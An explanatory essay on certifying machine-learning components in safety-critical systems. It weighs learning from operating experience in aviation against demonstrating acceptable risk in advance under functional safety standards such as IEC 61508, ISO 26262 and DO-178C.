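# Learning from failures or demonstrating safety in advance: how to certify machine learning in critical systems

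## What certification asks and why machine learning reopens the question

Critical systems, such as flight controls, car brakes and radiation therapy machines, are those whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Before such a system goes into use, it usually has to be certified, meaning that an independent body or a public authority finds that it meets the requirements for that use. For electronic and software systems, the requirements come largely from functional safety standards, which set out how to keep the risk from failures acceptable. The most general of these is IEC 61508. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and DO-178C has a similar role for aircraft software. These standards were developed around software that people write line by line. A machine-learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data, and engineers and regulators disagree about how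 it should qualify for use in a critical system.

One side holds that a system becomes safe mainly through operating experience, as people investigate each failure and near miss and correct the cause. The other side holds that the developer must show by argument and evidence that the risk is acceptably low before the system exposes anyone to it. The functional safety standards reflect this second view.

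Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, by the technology scholar John Downer, credits the reliability of modern jetliners to decades of learning from failures, but also calls rigorous analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital". Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) emphasizes analysis, because new technology often arrives faster than experience with it can accumulate, but still counts learning from experience as essential to all engineering. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a change of mindset, from investigating safety after accidents to having manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before broad use, but its Finding 5-5 also describes processes for learning from incidents in the field as essential.

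The dispute is over whether certification should rely mainly on operating experience or on a safety argument made in advance, and which of the two may be limited when a system enters service. People who trust experience will accept a less complete argument, provided that incident reporting and correction are strict, while those who trust demonstration want the argument nearly complete and treat later incidents as a check on it.

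### A pedestrian detector and the vocabulary of safety

A driverless car might use a pedestrian detector that marks where it finds people in each camera image and assigns a probability to each detection. Other software then decides whether to brake. The detector's behaviour comes from training on a large set of images in which human annotators have drawn boxes around the people.

A hazard is a set of circumstances that could lead to harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers a learned detector in an emergency braking system, identifies two hazards. A "missed pedestrian" is a person for whom the system fails to brake. "Ghost braking" is braking when there is no need to, which can also be fatal. A detector that raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking.

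Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies committee defines tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. No system is absolutely safe under this definition, and the tolerable level changes with time and use. The Wright brothers accepted a risk in flying that would be unacceptable today, and the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in military use than in commercial use.

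Functional safety standards use safety integrity levels to turn tolerable risk into targets for particular functions. The level, usually from 1 to 4, limits how often a function may fail and sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. Traffic lights at a junction might need level 1, and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft might need level 4. A higher level typically means more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on the design.

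All of this holds only within an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather, light and speeds. A car might be allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. A pedestrian detector that is good enough for those conditions may be far too unreliable outside a school on a wet evening.

The safety case ties these things together. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) takes its definition from a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment. For a driverless car, the top claim might be that it injures pedestrians no more often than some agreed rate on certain streets, supported by claims about the detector, the brakes, the planning software and the maintenance. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) raises an awkward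 question about this kind of definition: who or what handles a departure from the stated environment? A driverless car has to detect fog before it can slow down or pull over as a human driver would.

Certification applies to a whole system in its intended setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function of a specific aircraft. The reason they give is that hazards lie in the environment. A pedestrian detector on a laboratory bench, for example, endangers nobody. A certifier therefore needs to know more than the detector's accuracy, because the decision is about a specific car using that detector on specific streets at specific speeds.

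### From hazard analysis to monitoring

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on assurance for critical systems for decades, describe the traditional process in eight steps, and the National Academies committee gives a similar list. For the car, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. **Environment and function.** Engineers describe the streets, the traffic, the weather and the ways in which the camera itself can fail, and then what the car is supposed to do there.
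2. **Hazard analysis and risk assessment.** They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and judge how likely and how severe each is.
3. **Safety requirements.** *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has a short one at system level: the car must brake automatically if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. From this, engineers derive demands on the detector, for instance the share of people it must find at a given distance and the number of false alarms it may raise.
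4. **Requirements validation.** Engineers ask whether the requirements, if the system met them, would really deal with every hazard. A remedy can bring a hazard of its own. Radar might catch people whom the camera misses, but radar also picks up ghost objects from reflections, so the analysis starts another round.
5. **Design and verification.** The specification describes how the system is to work, and verification establishes that the finished system does what the specification and the safety requirements demand.
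6. **Approval.** The developer assembles the safety case, and the certifier or regulator decides whether the system may operate.
7. **Monitoring.** After approval the operator watches for anomalies and degradation. Most sector rules oblige the manufacturer to test and recertify the system after a change, according to the National Academies committee.

Operating experience thus already has a place at the end of the usual sequence. Most of the effort comes earlier, and for conventional software the verification step is strong. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes how it works in civil aviation. A functional specification states what the program must output for a given input. If a condition ψ holds at the start and the system S runs, then S must finish in a state where a condition φ holds. Once engineers can write φ down, they can tell what would count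 as wrong behaviour and derive tests from it. They trace each stage of the work back to the requirements and safety analyses, then measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires tests in which every decision in the program, and every condition within a decision, takes each possible outcome.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, sometimes together with the steps before it. Their example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Both sides can find some support in this record, because up-front demonstration has been very reliable on whether software meets its specification but weaker on whether anyone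 had foreseen the right dangers.

### What training on data changes

Machine learning makes it harder to specify how a system works and to verify it, which used to be the strong part of certification. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the difficulty to engineers' lack of firm knowledge about how a learned model operates in any particular instance.

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering assumes a human operator who can take over, behaviour deterministic enough to test, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before operation begins. Driverless cars challenge all four assumptions, though some of the difficulties would exist without machine learning. Emergency braking has to happen faster than any human could react, whatever technique detects the pedestrian, and a city street would be unpredictable even for hand-written software. Machine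 learning mainly undermines the specification, and therefore the ability to test the system against one.

Nobody can write a specification φ for a pedestrian, because it would have to describe, in terms of pixels, a child on a scooter, a man half hidden by a van and a woman carrying a mattress. Goodloe similarly asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be, even if an engineer had many gigabytes of bird pictures. The detector's training examples serve as its specification instead. The National Academies committee notes that such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on a form of smoothness, meaning that an image between two training examples should get a response between theirs.

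This difficulty does not affect every use of machine learning. Goodloe gives the example of collision avoidance between aircraft, which engineers already know how to solve by conventional means. They can therefore write a specification and require a learned version to meet it. They cannot do this for perception, which is the detector's only task.

Conventional testing has a smoothness assumption of its own, which people seldom write down. It came up in interviews by Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. They spoke to 15 experts between January and March 2024 about explainable AI, a family of methods for showing why a model gave the output it did. All 15 came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there, and the researchers chose them through their own networks for their knowledge of certification and of explainable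 AI. One interviewee, P5, named two assumptions that had helped people build and certify critical systems and that learned models violate:

- The "competent programmer hypothesis" holds that critical software does not fail in completely unpredictable ways, because a competent programmer wrote it and knows how to avoid the kinds of mistake that produce seemingly random errors. Nobody explicitly programmed the detector's decisions, and its errors may well look random.
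- The "uniformity hypothesis" holds that a test on one input stands for a whole class of similar inputs. If a braking program treats all speeds between 30 and 50 km/h with the same lines of code, a correct result at 40 is good reason to expect one at 41. With the detector, engineers have trouble saying which images form a class. Success with a pedestrian in a grey coat may not carry over to the same pedestrian in a yellow one.

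This is one expert's remark, paraphrased by the researchers, from a small study mainly about something else. But there is direct evidence against uniformity in image recognition. The National Academies committee reproduces a well-known kind of example, in which a change too small for people to see makes AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich.

Two other interviewees, P2 and P6, said that certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard and assumed that the evidence is correct. But if the evidence includes a computer-generated explanation of a learned model, that explanation can be wrong even when no one intends to deceive.

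Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors on the training data. It rarely removes them all, and even a perfect score on that data would not guarantee correct results on new images. Finding 3-1 of the National Academies study is that learned components have significant error rates, both because sensors capture the world incompletely, as when a parked car hides a child, and because the components are statistical by nature. The study also lists several more specific causes. Training favours common cases over rare ones, annotators forget or misplace boxes, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong cue, such as the snow in the background that one system used to tell bears from dogs.

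On ImageNet, a benchmark for naming the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent, while conventional methods allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because a mistake about one photograph is not a failure of a car. The camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and an error in one frame need not matter. But the frames are not independent, and a detector that fails to detect someone in a certain coat will probably fail in every frame until the car reaches them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* reports that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither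 rain nor construction zones.

More training data would help with yellow coats, but it does not establish how the system will handle cases that nobody thought to collect. On an open street, such cases will occur even inside the operating domain, and they can involve only ordinary people and objects. Koopman contrasts a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should go once the way is clear in the first case, but must wait until the worker turns the sign in the second.

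An obvious safeguard is a novelty detector, another learned component that flags images unlike those in training. To test one, engineers hold back some kinds of unusual object during training and count how many the detector flags. They repeat the test with different numbers of kinds included in training and extrapolate from the results to an error rate. This estimate is valid only if the unusual objects they thought of are representative of those the car will encounter, which no one can test before the car is on the street. Another concern is that networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires, so a detector can miss a new object that differs in some other way. A monitor that checks whether the car is still inside its operating domain depends on a similar assumption, but the National Academies committee thinks that assumption is easier to support, by having independent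 teams gather the test data.

According to Finding 3-7, the validity of learned components in general rests on assumptions, particularly about detecting novelty and departures from the operating domain, "which cannot be checked prior to deployment". Developers must assume that the training data vary in all the important ways in which novel inputs will differ. This is a committee's reasoning rather than an experimental result, but the conclusion seems hard to avoid, since a sample cannot show what lies outside it. Engineers can still measure in advance how often the detector misses people in the kinds of scene they know about. Conventional systems also depend on guesses about the world, as the 737 MAX showed. A learned detector builds some of those guesses into the component itself, through the choice of training images.

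Those who trust operating experience can take Finding 3-7 as near proof of their case, because only use can test the assumption. Those who trust demonstration in advance can answer that an assumption nobody can check is a reason to narrow the operating domain, add a safeguard that does not depend on learning, or keep the car off the street. The committee partly supports both views. In Finding 3-8 it asks for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain, and in Finding 3-3 it asks for a loop in which novelties found in service lead to new data and retraining.

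## The case for building safety from operating experience

In the early 1950s, airlines lost two de Havilland Comets, an early jet airliner. Investigators found that the rectangular windows caused stress fractures at their corners. Engineers had run pressurization tests, but Downer (2017) explains in *The Aviation Paradox* that the tests reproduced some important conditions imperfectly and missed the problem. Airliners have had oval windows ever since.

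The case for operating experience generalizes from stories like this one. Designers cannot foresee every hazard, so some show up only in operation. When one does, investigators can find its cause, and a correction then protects every copy of the system.

Engineers cannot foresee every failure, because a test only stands in for the real world and they have to judge in which respects the two should match. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests jet engines by running them at full power and firing birds into them from a cannon. It uses freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the type, number and speed of the birds. Engineers testing a pedestrian detector similarly have to judge which images to put in the test set. In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer disputes the common assumption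 that every failure points to an error that somebody could have foreseen.

The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, revealed a combination of failures that no accuracy score for the car's detector would have revealed. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reviewed 48 reports on the crash, including those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it lost the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a function meant to filter out false alarms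 then delayed any reaction for one second. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had looked away from the road 23 times in the last three minutes.

Uber's cars had already driven this circuit about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly met pedestrians crossing where they should not. But Uber had no safety management system to turn this experience into corrections, and according to press reports it did not always act quickly on safety concerns. Building safety from operating experience therefore requires a way to correct the problems it reveals, as well as mileage.

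Once someone has found the cause of a problem, software makes the correction easy to spread. When a human driver narrowly misses a cyclist, only that driver learns from it, but a company that finds the same near miss in one car's recordings can change the software in all of its cars.

People who want a safety argument in advance can accept most of this, but the defenders of experience go further. They argue that if the remaining hazards appear only in operation, more analysis beforehand eventually achieves little, and the system should enter service. Some add that delay causes avoidable deaths whenever the new system would be safer than what it replaces.

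### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The broader theory behind this view comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation, which he calls "trial without error", tries to prevent harm before it happens, through slow, centralized regulation of what people may try. Resilience means learning from errors how to recover in better shape, and it depends on many quick, decentralized trials. Wildavsky thinks resilience is usually better.

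Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reviews the book at length and sets out its three premises:

- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can be sure in advance what a new technology will do.
- **Connectedness.** The same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. A ban on emergency braking because of ghost braking, for instance, would also cost the lives it saves.
- **Sacrifice.** The whole stays safe only if its parts take risks, because a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt when a new danger arrives.

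Wildavsky concludes that policy should aim at net benefit and not at the absence of harm.

His preference for trial and error depends on how well people can predict the danger and how well they know what to do about it. He favours anticipation when both kinds of knowledge are good. If either is poor, he wants more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure may do harm of its own or block something that would have made people safer. He also accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, and he advises sampling the unknown "in small doses".

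A pedestrian detector on open streets falls on the resilience side of this rule, because engineers know fairly well what a car should do about a person in the road but cannot predict which people the detector will miss. A learned controller in a chemical plant does not, because a single error might poison a town, and Wildavsky would prevent harm on that scale in advance.

Martin Katzman, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute's journal, makes a similar distinction. He writes that anticipation is worthwhile for a familiar technology whose consequences are not catastrophic, but difficult or impossible for an unfamiliar one, where a general capacity to respond to emergencies may be more useful. He also points out that risk managers have long used the two strategies together.

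Short is more critical of Wildavsky, who takes the fact that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards as evidence that new technology does more good than harm. Short replies that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments had set up in anticipation of trouble. He thinks Wildavsky undervalues theory, without which experience is a poor guide to the next case. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that leads to safety, and the Uber crash somewhat supports that doubt. Trial and error may also be unfair, because the people who suffer from the errors may not be the ones who benefit.

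### The record of civil aviation

Wildavsky argues from examples, which Short calls selective. Civil aviation, however, has figures going back decades. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports on a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who estimated the worldwide risk of death per boarding on scheduled passenger flights.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
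|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about half in each decade and is now about 39 times lower than at the start, even though the last period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counts accidents of all kinds, most of which kill nobody. It counted 51 in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, and eight of these were fatal. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights.

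An unusual system for learning from accidents underlies these figures. After a serious accident, a specialist body such as the NTSB recovers the wreckage and flight recorders, reconstructs what happened and publishes its findings with recommendations. Under international rules, the investigation's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Regulators can then order a repair or design change on every aircraft of the type. Investigators sometimes spend years searching remote ocean floors for a single wreck, and Downer thinks few other branches of engineering, if any, go to such lengths.

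The industry also studies errors that hurt nobody. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run a confidential scheme in which pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This gives people a reason to report errors that might otherwise stay hidden until they caused a crash. The LSE reviewer of *Close Calls*, Macrae's book about how airlines handle such events, credits decades of this kind of work for the fall in risk.

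Designers also use the results. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how manufacturers planning a new airliner study the failures, delays, incidents and accidents of earlier models. The FAA may impose special conditions on a new design if service experience warrants them. Boeing collects its own lessons in "Design Objectives and Criteria", which its engineers consult when they start planning an aircraft. But learning from experience this way depends on investigators finishing their work, and IATA has complained that delayed investigations are holding back improvement, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

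The falling rate does not by itself show that learning from failures brought it down. In *Fatal Accidents*, Airbus credits both the new technologies in each generation of aircraft and continuous small improvements. Airbus sells new aircraft, so it has an interest in crediting new technology, but its explanation may still be partly right.

The deregulation of US airlines, which let new companies into the market, provides some more direct evidence. *Airline Safety*, a statistical study of the years that followed, found that between 1979 and 1986 the risk of death per flight was on average twelve times as high on new jet carriers as on established ones. Both groups had the same regulator, which suggests that the established carriers were safer partly because of what they had learned. The comparison is rough, because most of the new carriers had no fatal accidents, so the figure depends on a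 few crashes, and because new companies differ from old ones in more than experience.

### Why Downer credits service history over calculation

The FAA has to approve each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Downer argues that this approval works for a different reason from the official one, which is that it demonstrates the airliner's safety in advance.

Officially, each safety-critical system must show a mean time to failure of more than a billion flight-hours. No practicable test could run long enough to show that, so engineers test the parts and combine the results by calculation. If one channel of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and a second channel can do the same job, the chance that both fail is

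1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two channels is valid only if the channels fail independently, and often they do not. Birds fly in flocks, for instance, so an aircraft that has just sucked a bird into one engine is more likely to suck one into the other.

Each further digit of reliability makes such gaps matter more. To go from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, engineers have to account for events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. Downer calls this the "march of nines". If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, the tests and models would have to be almost perfect, and nobody can know that they are. The calculations therefore should not be believable. Yet airlines have flown thousands of aircraft of a single type almost continuously for years, and their safety records are in line with what the calculations predicted.

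According to Downer, regulators mostly judge a new airliner by the service history of older ones. Once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new type to be about as reliable. Armies similarly know from experience how often their rifles will jam.

This works only if new airliners closely resemble old ones, and the industry is careful to keep them similar. Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials were expected to save a lot of weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades before building them into airliners. Military aircraft are far less reliable, by orders of magnitude according to Downer, and have served as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

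Keeping designs stable also keeps old lessons useful. Many of these lessons are specific, such as how metal fatigues between certain arrangements of rivets when the air is moist and salty. If the rivets change, the lesson may no longer apply. Downer argues that a regulator needs a similar predecessor with a good record to predict a new airliner's reliability, but that to make airliners reliable in the first place, the industry also had to keep investigating failures and refining the design.

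Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, whose wings, alloys, cruising altitude and landing gear all departed from normal practice. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights altogether, roughly as many as the world's airlines now make in half a day. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A rate calculated from one crash is very uncertain, but the record does not support the official prediction either.

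Downer's account is a historical interpretation, and it may understate the value of analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a record of software verification which suggests that at least one kind of work done in advance has been extremely effective. Downer also acknowledges that many aviation engineers regard the switch to composites as a radical innovation. If they are right, the industry can absorb more novelty than his theory implies.

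Downer and Wildavsky both trust experience, but they draw nearly opposite lessons about new technology. Wildavsky wants many trials of new things and fears what society loses when regulators discourage them. In Downer's account, airliners became safe in an industry that rejected most innovations for decades. He does not recommend that other industries put a system into service and learn as they go. He writes that it would be unacceptable to design an airliner whose reliability would become apparent only over time. In his book *Rational Accidents*, he concludes that the success of jetliners should make people doubt the safety of other technologies that claim similar reliability.

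### A learning loop for machine learning

For machine learning, the most direct support for this view comes from Finding 3-3 of the National Academies committee. In an open world, a system will encounter new kinds of things even inside its operating domain. A driverless car, for example, will eventually encounter a type of vehicle that did not exist when engineers trained it. The committee says the car must detect that the vehicle is unfamiliar, and engineers must then collect examples of it, some for training and some for verification. They retrain the perception system and adjust the path planning so that the car behaves properly around the new vehicle. The committee treats this loop as a requirement for any system in an open world, so engineers can never finish the perception system before it enters service.

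The novelty detector that starts the loop is imperfect, so engineers may learn of the new vehicle only from a near miss or a crash. Retraining therefore still needs investigations like those in aviation.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where specialists from aviation, the car industry, machine learning and safety engineering discussed this problem. Participants noted that engineers know what to test in hardware because it obeys physical laws, and in conventional software because it obeys logical ones. Learned models have no comparable theory yet. The report concludes that, for now, this limits them to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept, and that developers should use these "low-criticality applications" as learning opportunities.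 One example could be a detector that counts pedestrians for a city's traffic planners, since missing a person would make the count less accurate without hurting anyone.

The participants wanted to use both experience from such uses and desk analysis to help build the missing theory. This partly answers Short's complaint that trial and error neglects theory. Such uses also do for learned components roughly what military aircraft did for airliners, at much lower cost.

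Another session was about how a system with learned components could reach a high safety integrity level. Some experts at the seminar expected that, for the foreseeable future, people will establish the integrity of these systems by experiment rather than through the rigour of the development process. This view gives only limited support to the case for operating experience, because experiments can take place on a test track as well as in service. But it implies that a careful development process will not be enough by itself.

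### How far the aviation analogy holds

Aviation learned from experience with the benefit of enormous operating exposure, accidents the industry could survive, open reporting and designs that changed slowly. Machine-learned components meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Exposure is the easiest to obtain, at least for mass products. Cars could accumulate experience as airliners do, although statistics limit what even a large fleet's failure-free miles can prove. A learned controller that runs in only a few plants is more like a nuclear reactor. Only about 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. They were of several types and often adapted to their sites, and Downer argues that their records are too limited to confirm anyone's predictions. Experience from one place may also not apply in another. The National Academies committee describes medical imaging systems that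 learn from patients at a university hospital and then make more errors at a hospital that treats, say, military veterans or people from rural areas.

Early plane crashes usually killed the people on board, but the aviation industry could survive them because each crash was limited in scale and regulators could ground the other aircraft. After the Paris crash in 2000, Concorde lost its airworthiness certificate and the fleet stayed grounded for over a year. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian also causes a limited accident, but every car in a fleet may run the same detector, so one bad update exposes everyone near any of those cars to the same risk on the same day. Wildavsky's argument that the parts of a system should take risks for the sake of the whole works best when the parts differ from one another. Lessons from one accident can also come too late to prevent the next, as the second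 737 MAX crash showed.

Driverless cars provide better data for learning from failures than aviation does, but much of it stays inside companies. Pilots report the near misses they notice, while a car can record every object it misclassified, including those it passed without incident. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar thought such recordings could matter for safety even when nothing visible had gone wrong. They also observed that companies treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes it hard for others to evaluate a model, and they saw a clear need for a safety culture that avoids blame and encourages reports.

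Stable design is the condition that learned components meet least well. Engineers could change the shape of airliner windows without changing the wings, but retraining a detector on pictures of people in yellow coats may change its response to any other picture, including ones it used to get right. The Dagstuhl participants discussed this problem in the case of developers who build up a record of miles without a crash. Relying on such a record means assuming that the software version stayed the same throughout, which may not be true. After a crash, the manufacturer may also argue that it should no longer count because the next version has fixed the fault.

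Regulators have had a milder form of this difficulty with aircraft. They could ask for more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but Downer points out that they could never define the term exactly. Deciding whether a retrained detector is a light modification is much harder, because its code may be identical to the old version's while millions of the numbers inside it have changed.

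Defenders of operating experience can partly answer this objection. Developers can hold a model fixed between releases and keep its architecture and operating domain the same across releases. They can also turn each failure into a permanent test that all later versions must pass. The committee's loop already requires verification data on each new kind of object, so the tests would accumulate even as the model changed. The lessons would be kept largely in the tests, whereas in aviation they are built into the aircraft. The tests would protect people from a return of known failures, but a new version could still fail on a scene that earlier versions had handled and that nobody had saved as a test.

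Defenders can add, correctly, that aviation did not start out with stable designs. The Comet was radical in its day, and the industry settled on its present basic design partly by learning from aircraft like it. But Downer thinks that anyone who wants the same reliability from a fundamentally different design has to start almost from the beginning, and military aircraft took many of the early losses for civil aviation. Low-criticality uses might absorb the early failures of learned components in the same way, but their lessons will carry over only as far as the component and its surroundings stay the same in the more dangerous use.

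## The case for demonstrating acceptable risk in advance

Operating experience accumulates only while people are exposed to the system. Functional safety standards require a demonstration that the risk is acceptable before anyone is exposed, though they differ in how far they quantify it.

### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 deals with safety functions, the actions an electronic system takes to prevent a dangerous event or limit its effects. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel whose safety valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers take this requirement from the hazard analysis. They take the valve's required dependability from the risk assessment, which in this example calls for a 150-fold reduction in risk.

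The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with its own band of failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

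Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives two sets of failure rates, one for systems that work all the time and one for systems that rarely have to act. Engineers use the hourly failure rate for a car's brake controller and the chance of failing when needed for a safety valve. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of that chance, and a factor of 150 puts the valve at level 2. If an accident would otherwise kill one person every 10 years, a level 1 function with a factor of 80 would reduce that to one person every 800 years.

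The table stops at level 4 because its limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour are about the best that a complex system can currently achieve, according to a draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The British safety regulator, HSE, also rejects any claim below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

These figures make most sense for parts that wear out. Relays fail at random, and engineers can estimate the rate by watching many of them. But a mistake in the specification or the code is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC calls this a systematic failure and states that its probability "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore lists measures against such mistakes for each step of development, with more demanding ones at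 higher levels. A developer who meets all the requirements may then claim that the safety function achieves its target failure rate. Since all software faults are systematic, the claim for software depends entirely on those measures.

The standard's current edition dates from 2010. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, report that it does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, partly because AI makes software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. The entry in the standard's table is for AI that corrects faults, a narrower use than detecting pedestrians, but Sovrano and Masetti read it as ruling out AI in general and say it has kept AI out of much critical infrastructure.

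IEC (2026) lists the vote on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three classes. The standard applies as it stands to class I, software that existing safety methods can handle. It applies to class II only together with a separate specification. For class III, the draft mentions integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. A deep neural network that detects pedestrians would be hard to place in class I.

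### Two standards for cars

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels run from A to D, and engineers assign them based on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could still avoid it. A driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian scores badly on all three, so its emergency braking would probably need level D. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that the standard also requires a safety case.

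The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, does not mention AI. Sovrano and Masetti infer that the standard allows AI, since it never advises against it. ISO has released a new version of the software part for comment, and UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* predicts that the third edition will appear in 2027 and adapt the software requirements to machine learning.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or corrupted memory. A detector that misses a person in a yellow coat may not be malfunctioning, because it is doing what its training made it do. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise because the specification was inadequate or because the system works but does not perform well enough. The current edition (ISO, 2022) is under review. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both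 the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The recommendation for release is in clause 12 and the activities during operation are in clause 13, so the standard includes learning from service but places the decision on risk first.

ISO 21448 also covers machine learning in more detail than the other standards in force. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists a part of its annex on the subject. Fresz and colleagues report that the standard recommends checking whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data or on accidental features of the images. Developers can make this check a test that the model must pass. A separate ISO specification (2024) gives more detailed guidance on AI in road vehicles.

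### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The billion-hour target that Downer questions is an interpretation of a rule for large aircraft, which requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

US and European guidance explains where the billion comes from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

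10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The best-known target for demonstrating safety in advance was derived from operating experience and an assumed round number. The limit in IEC 61508 happens to be the same figure, but it only restricts what a developer may claim.

DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, sets no target failure rate. It assigns software to one of five levels, A to E, according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives for planning, development, review and testing, while level D has 26 and level E none. IEC 61508 lets developers use rigorous development to support a claim about failure rates, but DO-178C states that a level does not imply a failure rate. When engineers calculate whether a flight control system meets the target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours,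 they include the failure rates of its sensors and computers but have no figure to enter for the code.

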